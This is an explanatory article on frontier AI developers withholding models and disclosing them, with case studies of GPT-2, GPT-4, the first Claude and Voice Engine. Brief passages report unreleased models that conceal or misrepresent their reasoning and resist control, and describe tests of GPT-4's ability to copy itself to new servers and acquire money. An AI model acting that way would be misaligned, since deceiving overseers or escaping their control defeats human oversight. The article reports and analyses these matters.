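# Public Disclosure of Withheld Frontier AI Models and Capabilities

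## What it means to withhold a model and to say so

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, keep some of the models they train to themselves and offer some only to a few chosen customers. A withheld model is a trained model that its developer has decided, for whatever reason, not to make generally available. A model is generally available if any customer who accepts the developer's ordinary terms can use it. Developers decide separately whether to tell the public about a withheld model, and their choices have varied.

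Suppose a company finishes training a model in March. In tests, the model finds serious flaws in widely used software and writes code that exploits them, so the managers decide not to sell it. In April, they could publish a statement saying that the model exists, that attackers could misuse it, and that only forty security firms will have access until the company has a filter that reliably blocks requests for attacks. They could instead say nothing, and employees would use the model every day while customers, rivals and officials still believed that the company's best model was the one on sale. This is a quiet delay, in which the developer holds back a finished model without telling the public that it exists or is awaiting release. Or the managers could stay silent in the spring and mention in September, in one paragraph of a long risk report, that since March the company has had a model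 stronger than anything it sells.

The model and the danger if somebody steals it are the same in each version, but other people's options in the meantime differ. After the April statement, a hospital that runs the affected software has a reason to speed up its updates, and a legislator has a reason to ask questions. Under the quiet delay, neither has a reason to act. The legislator can still use the September paragraph, but it comes six months late for the hospital.

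A withheld model may still concern the public. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, writes that thieves can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), employees can misuse the model, and it may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR argues that developers who announce models only on release impose these risks on people who don't know about them and haven't consented to them.

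### From training to general availability

Companies usually deploy a model internally before they release it. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, write that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in use inside the company before the public gets them. The internal version can differ considerably from the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request, and internal systems that can launch training runs.

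Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. Much of the literature reserves the term for models that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject this because a company may also use a publicly sold model for its most sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data. They prefer "unreleased models" for those that outsiders cannot get. Their objection is a good one, and it leads to the simplest definition, which is any use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. A withheld model may therefore be in daily use inside the company or not in use at all.

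Developers sometimes require tests or a waiting period before this stage as well. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of tests before it gave its staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release in 2026. In November 2026, the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

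Outside testing may come next or happen at the same time. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes releases in which auditors and red-teamers (experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses) get a model before the public does. Such testers can also examine models with no release date. For example, METR published a risk report in May 2026 after four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had let it use the strongest models they had in-house.

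Restricted access limits a model to users whom the developer has chosen or vetted. The usual argument for it, given in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), is that if a small group uses a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption, and a fault does less harm than it would among millions of users. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, so "released" is a matter of degree.

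A developer can disclose a model while its own staff are still testing it, when the first partners get access, or on the day of launch. Many wait until launch, when they publish a system card, a document on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A model that never launches may never get one. Once a model is generally available, customers also find faults and talk about them, which is a check that earlier stages lack. Kwon and Casper observe that during internal deployment, outsiders get information only from the company, and only when the company chooses to share it.

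### Five things a developer can disclose

Disclosure can be a one-line announcement or a two-hundred-page document. A developer can disclose that a model exists, what it can do, why the developer is withholding it, who has access, and what would change the decision. The invented company's two statements differ greatly on these five items, and a developer that quietly delays a model discloses none of them.

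| Item | April statement | September paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Yes, within weeks | Yes, after six months |
| What it can do | Finds and exploits flaws in widely used software | "Stronger" than the products on sale |
| Why the company is holding it back | Attackers could misuse it | Nothing |
| Who has access | Staff and forty security firms | Nothing |
| What would change the decision | A filter that reliably blocks requests for attacks | Nothing |

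Each disclosure carries its own risk. Even revealing that a model exists can alert competitors to a new training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give such information to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay. Capabilities are more sensitive, but they count a broad account of how internal models differ from public ones among the four most important disclosures, because they think it helps outsiders greatly and has little downside for the company. If the public also knows roughly how many employees can use a powerful model, and how senior they are, it can judge how far control over that model rests with a few people.

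The paper's list of example disclosures includes neither the reason for withholding a model nor the conditions for releasing it. That fits its subject, which is how companies use models internally, whether or not they also sell them. But both items are important when a model is withheld. Outsiders need the reason to tell a safety decision from a sales plan, and they need the conditions to tell later whether the developer met its own standard or quietly dropped it.

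### Reasons for not releasing

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for a report in the news outlet Axios. Fear that a model is unsafe is one reason to withhold it, but there are at least four others, so an unreleased model was not necessarily withheld out of fear.

The danger of misuse is the reason for withholding a model that gets the most attention. OpenAI gave this reason in 2019 when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use them to mass-produce plausible fake text. Another reason is unreliable behaviour, which a filter on users' requests would not fix because the problem comes from the model itself, even when its user means well. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying the Axios report, describes unreleased systems that conceal their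 reasoning or give misleading explanations of it, and researchers who have no dependable way to control them in internal tests.

The remaining reasons need not involve danger. A very large model may cost more to run than customers will pay for its answers. A company may also hold back a finished model to launch it alongside another product or to deny rivals a useful tool. Delaney and Acharya expect this last motive to grow, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell competitors the same help. Developers also build some models only for research or in-house work. Google's engineers, for example, have used a coding assistant that the company trained on its proprietary data and keeps for internal use.

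Developers may withhold a model for reasons other than danger, and often have several reasons at once. They also have some interest in which reasons the public hears, because calling a model dangerous advertises its strength in a way that citing high running costs does not. Even a sincere safety reason may not be based on a finding about a particular model. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development. He also delayed early training of the next model by six weeks, which he described as a precaution rather than a response to a security or safety risk.

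The inference fails in the other direction too. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

### Two older ways of announcing a danger without the details

Computer security has a fairly settled routine for warning people about a weakness without arming attackers. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure as gathering information from the people who find flaws, sharing it with those who need it, and disclosing the flaws and their remedies to various parties, including the public. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled such reports since 1988. Usually the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC typically waits 45 days from the first attempt to reach the vendor. Google Project Zero (2019), a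 team that looks for unknown flaws, allows 90 days. If the vendor ships a fix within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix; otherwise it publishes them at the deadline. For example, a flaw reported on 1 March becomes public on 1 May if the fix arrives on 1 April, and on 30 May if no fix arrives.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero added a step that closely resembles announcing a withheld model. Willis (2025) promised that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. In early November 2026, for example, its *Reporting Transparency* list showed that Apple had received a report about its macOS Frameworks on 30 October and had until 28 January 2027. The early notice helps companies that build on other firms' components prepare for a fix. Willis accepted that it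 would draw attention to unfixed bugs, but he argued that the existence of a flaw in complex software no longer alarms anyone. That defence applies poorly to AI, because the existence of a model with a new and dangerous ability may be exactly what rivals and attackers want to know.

AI developers and researchers have borrowed from this routine more than once. OpenAI used a term from computer security when it called its handling of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". METR compares dangerous capabilities with zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. It argues that a responsible finder does not announce such flaws at once, and that some secrecy about a model likewise adds some security. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a similar routine for AI, in which a US government coordinator would receive evidence of dangerous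 capabilities and pass it to the agencies and companies able to prepare defences before the public heard of it.

The likeness is weakest in the remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that disclosure works in software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits instead. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a voice they know, which no software update can remove. The argument applies less to a model that is dangerous because it can find software flaws, since programmers can patch each flaw it finds, though the model can still find more.

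The two cases also differ in who controls the timing. The person who finds a software flaw is often an outsider who will publish on day 90 even if the vendor objects. The developer of a withheld model discovers the danger, owns the model and decides when to disclose.

Biologists fought over a similar question in 2011 and 2012. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In September 2011, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it passed between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team had similar results, and the two groups sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government,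 recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Authorised researchers would still receive the full methods. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the panel reversed itself and backed full publication of revised papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that the panel never had legal power over publication.

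The panel's first recommendation resembles withholding a model under restricted access. Everyone would know the result and the reason for caution, but only vetted people would get the means to reproduce it. However, the advice came from a body outside the two laboratories, whereas an AI developer can weigh the risks of its own model alone. A developer can also cut off a model that runs on its own servers, provided nobody has stolen the weights, while nobody can recall a method once a journal has printed it. The panel changed its mind within about three months, before the journals had published redacted versions, so the episode doesn't show whether partial secrecy can last. Finally, unlike a redacted method awaiting publication, a withheld model may already be in use, with its developer relying on it to write code and prepare training data for its successor.

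## GPT-2 in 2019: a withheld model announced and released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said in the same post that it would not release the model. This was unusual because AI researchers then generally published the models they trained. Commentators still bring up the case when a developer withholds a model, as they did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 could continue in a matching style for a page or more. OpenAI picked its published samples by hand and reported that a good one usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable.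 On technical subjects the text could be poor, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

With the announcement, OpenAI published a technical paper, samples of the largest model's writing, code for generating text and a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months. Dario Amodei, now at Anthropic, was one of the announcement's authors.

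On the day of the announcement, the public learned that GPT-2 existed, roughly what it could do and why OpenAI was withholding it. OpenAI's post named no outside users. It gave a date for reconsidering the decision but no test that the model would have to pass before release.

### Four releases in nine months

The February post contained no schedule for further releases. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, when it published the second-smallest model. OpenAI revised its parameter counts slightly during the year, which is why accounts of GPT-2 disagree about the model sizes.

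| Date in 2019 | Model released (parameters) | Size as first reported | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, samples, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | A report on the first six months, a template agreement for sharing models |
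| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) gives the date of the last step. By then, OpenAI had withheld its largest model for 264 days, or nearly nine months.

At each step OpenAI compared the next model with what people could already get. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and it believed that many others could already train something similar. In August it planned to release the largest model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million model changed its mind.

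From May, OpenAI gave outside researchers restricted access to the two largest models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, lists four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how readers reacted to the models' text, the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

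The template agreement in the same report limited each outside partner testing the model to approved uses and required an update every four weeks. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without its written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

### How convincing and how detectable the text was

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested GPT-2 articles that a person had chosen as the best outputs. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged these articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. However, a spammer producing thousands of articles would not have time to choose the best by hand.

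Their second study, dated October 2019, no longer used a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program stripped out stray advertisements. The researchers recruited 200 people per model online, and each person read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

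| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the largest model's best stories scored higher. Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected it was fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

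In November OpenAI cited the small last gain as a reason to release the largest model. This was a fair use of the numbers, but the sample was modest, at two hundred readers per model, and every story grew out of a single news item. The study measured its largest gain between the 355-million and 774-million models, and OpenAI had already released the latter in August. When a developer compares each release with the previous one, every gain can look small even if the total gain is large.

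OpenAI also built detectors for GPT-2's output. It tested the first, a simple statistical classifier, on an even mix of human and machine text, so guessing would be right half the time. On the model's most varied style of output, accuracy fell from 88 per cent for the smallest model to 74 per cent for the largest. When OpenAI restricted the model to its 40 most likely words at each step, the figures were 97 and 93 per cent. A later detector, built by retraining another company's language model, caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text.

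OpenAI did not consider this good enough to rely on a detector alone. If such a detector also misjudged 5 per cent of human writing, a platform that ran it on a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, which would cut the false alarms to between 100 and 1,000. Users could also make detection harder by retraining the model. One detector's accuracy dropped to 76 per cent after OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

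### Little misuse, and what that was worth as evidence

OpenAI monitored public websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report some talk of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people planning misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. The report attributes the talk, which had faded by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement, in which OpenAI had warned of misuse.

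The Middlebury researchers showed what a more capable group could do with GPT-2 by retraining it on extremist writing from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. Each version soon picked up the vocabulary of its sources and produced fairly consistent propaganda. The researchers were experts, and they reported no cases of extremists doing this themselves.

The monitoring was limited as evidence about the largest model because forum users had only the smaller versions from February to November. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

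Jack Clark, who worked on OpenAI's announcement and later joined Anthropic, revisited the misuse forecasts five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He writes that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and that the harm had so far been less than OpenAI expected. He thinks the team imagined what an evil OpenAI would do, when few groups had comparable skill. Misuse spread once products became easy enough for anybody to use. The team had not listed the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing low-grade text to earn money online.

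### The replications

OpenAI knew in February that others could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit the number of organisations that would do so at first and to give researchers more time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The two best-documented attempts came from students.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, worked on replicating the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. A Google programme for researchers lent him the computing power for free, which would otherwise have been the main expense. In June he announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

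Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much weaker than the original. His *Addendum* compares the two on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy scored 109.47. He suspected that his copy wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2, although it had the right number of parameters and he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI. The published method and enough hardware were not sufficient to reproduce GPT-2 because OpenAI had left out important details of the training.

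Leahy decided not to publish the model, though not mainly because it was weak. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes his essay of the same name, recounts that he spoke for an hour with Clark and two colleagues at OpenAI and remained unconvinced. A researcher at another institute then persuaded him by arguing that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should be used to delaying a release for more tests without fear of ridicule.

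In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model and their reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most tests. They adapted code from Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news, and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that withholding GPT-2 protected nobody because so many people could replicate it, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

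OpenAI could therefore delay public access to a model of this kind for about six months, although it withheld its own model for nearly nine. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, cites the Brown work as proof that a skilled bad actor with enough computing power could have copied GPT-2. In OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues similarly concede that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version.

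The six months reflect a training cost that students could cover with donated computing time. A model that cost far more to train would stay out of their reach for longer, but not forever, because training costs fall. Clark estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, links to instructions for training the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20.

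People were still downloading the replacement for the withheld training data nearly 500,000 times a month after the dispute had ended, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Clark suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had just released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. The Brown students' subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits that suspicion. But other laboratories had commercial and scientific reasons to build such models anyway, and nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing.

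### Criticism of the decision

Reaction among language researchers was mostly hostile. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media coverage. Clark remembers people calling the decision strange marketing, a betrayal of the openness in the company's name, and the work of young people who did not understand the world they were making claims about.

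The announcement brought OpenAI attention and ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, but the company may have welcomed the headlines and also believed its own warning. Publicity alone is a poor explanation for what it did in the following months, when it paid for studies, shared the model with outside researchers and published results suggesting that the version it had feared most was barely more convincing than the one before.

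The complaint that nobody outside OpenAI could check the warning is harder to answer. In February, readers had only hand-picked samples and a much weaker model, and the partnerships came three months later. Clark now partly agrees with the complaint. He writes that OpenAI had compared synthetic news with real news but had run no experiment to support its claim that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others.

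Withholding the model also hindered research. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an item in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, recalls that the decision "rankled many" because scientists could not reproduce the results without the code and training details. The Brown students soon came close, but they had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its data, and the GPT-2 authors never answered their messages. A scientist without Google's help could not have afforded the attempt.

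Some critics thought that withholding the model made society less safe. An essay quoted in Wikipedia's article *GPT-2* argues that Photoshop did little harm in thirty years because everyone knows about it, and that people learn to distrust fakes by living with the tool. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replies that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The Photoshop argument would be stronger if OpenAI had kept GPT-2 secret, because the announcement told the public that a model could generate fake text, though people learn less from reading about a tool than from using it.

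### A rehearsal for stronger models

OpenAI's main answer was that its decision to withhold GPT-2 was partly an experiment, as it had said from the start. It hoped that other developers would use the decision as a case study when considering whether to release their own models. By November, this purpose had become more important than the original one. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 protected very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

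A good argument for rehearsing on a fairly harmless model is that mistakes then do little damage. But the public hears the rehearsal as a real warning. If the danger does not appear, people may take the next warning less seriously, even though the next model may warrant it more. In 2024, Clark advised that anyone who breaks with a field's norms because of an imagined future should expect a counterreaction.

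OpenAI had no power over other laboratories and made only modest requests of them. Solaiman and colleagues recommend that developers develop principles for weighing the benefits of a release against its harms. They also want better arrangements for outside researchers to study unreleased models, such as vetting a researcher once for access to several models. Finally, they ask developers to talk to each other before publishing. In February, OpenAI had not known how soon anyone else would have a similar model, and it later struggled to find out how far the replications had progressed.

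Several developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, published a conversational system but held back its large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first released only the smaller versions of their Grover model and gave other researchers early access, even though they argued that releasing strong generators helps people build detectors. Salesforce published its model CTRL with an analysis of the social effects of such systems. Nvidia, meanwhile, trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest.

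AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and justified the choice by noting that the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover were the same size. This rule is easy to follow, but it lets the least cautious developer set the limit for everyone, because each release makes others of the same size seem acceptable.

Most of the evidence for this imitation comes from OpenAI's own reports, which end in November 2019 and so cannot show whether the practice lasted into 2020. OpenAI discussed shared rules in March 2019 with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups. The two began a joint project on publication norms in June, but the work was still unfinished and unpublished in November.

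## Delays and demonstrations from 2022 to 2024: GPT-4, the first Claude and Voice Engine

In 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI each trained a language model stronger than any available to the public. Both companies withheld their models for months and explained the delay only around the time it ended. In 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2 and declined to release it on the same day. OpenAI moved back towards that approach in March 2024, when it described Voice Engine, a system that imitates a person's voice, while still withholding the system's most sensitive function.

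| | First Claude | GPT-4 | Voice Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer had the model | Spring 2022 | August 2022 | Late 2022 |
| Developer explained the delay | 8 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 29 March 2024 |
| Time between the two | About 9 to 12 months | About 7 months | About 15 to 18 months |
| Access at that point | Deployment had begun | Released the same day | Voice cloning for chosen partners only |

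### GPT-4: trained by August, released in March

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). The accompanying *GPT-4 System Card* disclosed that OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022 and had been testing and changing it since.

OpenAI has given two figures for the length of this work. The current system card reports six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch, but the web page *GPT-4*, a collection of facts about the model, quotes a version that gives eight months. The launch post, which Willison (2023) excerpts, describes six months of "iteratively aligning" the model. August to mid-March is about seven months. OpenAI adds in a footnote that some safety work began even earlier, so the figures may cover different work.

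OpenAI also modified GPT-4 between finishing it in August and releasing it in March. OpenAI describes an early version, which it had trained to follow instructions, and a launch version, which it had trained further to refuse harmful requests. It ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. Part of the delay was therefore ordinary development. But the early version already had most of the abilities that mattered to outsiders. It also had fewer restraints, and gave more help than the launch version with planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods.

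More than 50 outside experts, whom OpenAI began recruiting in August, examined GPT-4 during these months. One used it to draft phishing emails aimed at a company's employees. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire money, and found it ineffective at this. The centre never had the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged had improved in ways relevant to the test, so it could not fully check the model OpenAI was about to release.

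The public knew much less about GPT-4. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5, although it had finished training GPT-4 about three months earlier. In January 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the company would release GPT-4 only when it was confident it could do so safely and responsibly, according to Tech Monitor. Rumours were circulating that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Altman called the rumour mill "ridiculous" and the number "complete bullshit".

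This was only partly a quiet delay. Altman talked openly about GPT-4 and gave a general condition for its release, but OpenAI did not publish the training date or the test results until March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. Law schools and examiners learned of this improvement on the day their students could start using the model.

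OpenAI could have given them some notice. Shortly after training began, its researchers used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power to predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Before training ended, they also predicted its success rate on most of a set of programming problems. These forecasts were narrow, and OpenAI warned that some abilities remain hard to predict, but the company had a fair idea of the model's general strength well before August.

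In 2023 OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but withheld its size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Readers therefore had no official figure to compare with the rumoured 100 trillion parameters. This partly reversed OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 in 2019, when it published the method and withheld the model.

### What forecasters said about waiting longer and launching quietly

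In the system card, OpenAI briefly discussed "acceleration risk", the risk that launching GPT-4 could contribute to a race between developers in which safety standards fall, bad norms spread and powerful AI arrives sooner. It cited this concern as one reason for its six months of safety work.

To estimate the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing things such as the launch's timing, its publicity or the way OpenAI sold the product would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that acceleration would fall if OpenAI waited another six months, until September 2023, or if it publicized the launch more quietly than it had publicized GPT-3 in 2020.

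OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. The closest it came to explaining why was a general remark that the launch balanced reducing risk against enabling good uses and learning from deployment. It was more specific about publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that a quiet strategy can have limited effect, particularly when a product offers a new ability that anyone can easily use. It didn't name those launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI had introduced it as a research preview, and Tech Monitor reported that its success surprised Altman.

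OpenAI did not say in the passage how many forecasters took part, which indicators they used or how large an effect they expected, so outsiders cannot tell whether delaying six more months would have slowed the race a lot or hardly at all. The company called the approach experimental.

The exercise also gives only limited support for secrecy, because the forecasters considered how much publicity to give the launch of a product that millions of people would then use and discuss, not whether to announce a withheld model. Silence might work better for a model that stays inside the company, since no customers would be talking about it. OpenAI's separate study of international stability has the same limit. It found that GPT-4 would most probably affect other countries by raising demand for competing products there, and much of that demand would come from people seeing GPT-4 in use.

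OpenAI published the forecast on launch day, so anyone convinced by it that the company should wait until September learned of that option after the company had rejected it.

### The first Claude: two sentences in March 2023

Anthropic explained its delay in releasing Claude in two sentences of *Core views on AI safety*, a long essay dated 8 March 2023. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to prioritize safety research over public deployment. It had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed.

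Perrigo's 2024 *TIME* profile, *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had roughly 50 employees. If so, Anthropic explained the decision publicly about six to nine months later. Anthropic said that the model had existed for most of a year and had been ahead of public systems, but did not describe what Claude had been able to do in 2022 or say how it had measured the gap.

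The sentences appear in a passage on why Anthropic generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable. The company did not want to speed up progress in the field, so it also tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities, even without publishing anything. On this view, demonstrating Claude might have accelerated the AI race almost as much as selling it.

Amodei has since given a blunter account. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) also quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive". His recollections come nearly four years later and make his own company look good. But they match the 2023 essay on the main point, and giving up a head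 start on ChatGPT probably did cost Anthropic a good deal.

The decision responded to the circumstances of 2022 and did not become a standing rule. A commenter in the forum thread *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. By the commenter's account, the company said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead of other models at release.

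### Whether restraint has to be secret

In an extract from the *TIME* profile reposted as *Prisoner’s dilemma* (2024), Amodei compares the 2022 decision to a prisoner’s dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but if both do, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Similarly, AI developers would all have more time for safety work if they all waited, but the first to release wins the customers. Amodei complains that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones.

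This is a reasonable argument for not releasing a model, but a weaker one for keeping quiet about it. A developer that wants its rivals to hold back too has to let them see that it is holding back. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner make a related point about costly signals, which are statements or actions that harm the sender if it breaks its word. Had Anthropic announced in 2022 that it would keep Claude for research until some stated condition was met, breaking that promise would have damaged its reputation. Instead it accepted the commercial disadvantage of waiting but did so privately, so competitors couldn't respond and regulators couldn't learn from it.

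Anthropic could reply that an announcement would itself have shown every laboratory that a far better chatbot was within reach. That worry is serious, but Amodei's own account weakens it in this case. He told Kamath that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" at the time. If so, the strongest rivals had less to learn from an announcement than everybody else did. ChatGPT then set off the race within months of Anthropic's decision, and nobody can say how much sooner the race would have started if Anthropic had announced its model.

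The silence also disadvantaged people outside the industry. Teachers had no warning of the chatbots their pupils would use that winter. Academic safety researchers could not ask to study Claude, though Anthropic was keeping it for safety research. Critics might have argued that the company was denying people a useful tool, or that it should not have trained such a model at all, but they could not do so until the matter was settled.

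### Voice Engine: a public warning before a release

Voice Engine uses text and a 15-second recording of a person speaking to generate speech that closely resembles that person's voice. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced on 29 March that the company would "preview but not widely release this technology at this time".

OpenAI mainly withheld Voice Engine's ability to copy anyone's voice, since the model itself was already in use. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022, and from September 2023 it supplied the voices in ChatGPT's voice mode. Customers could choose only from a fixed set of voices, based on samples that professional actors had recorded. Only a few partners, who had begun private tests in late 2023, could use the copying ability.

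The announcement covered more than OpenAI's first post on GPT-2. OpenAI published samples of the cloned speech and named five partners. One of them, a neuroscience institute attached to Brown University's medical school, had used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. Partners could not impersonate anyone without consent or legal right, needed the original speaker's explicit agreement, and had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI added a watermark to trace the audio and monitored how partners used the system.

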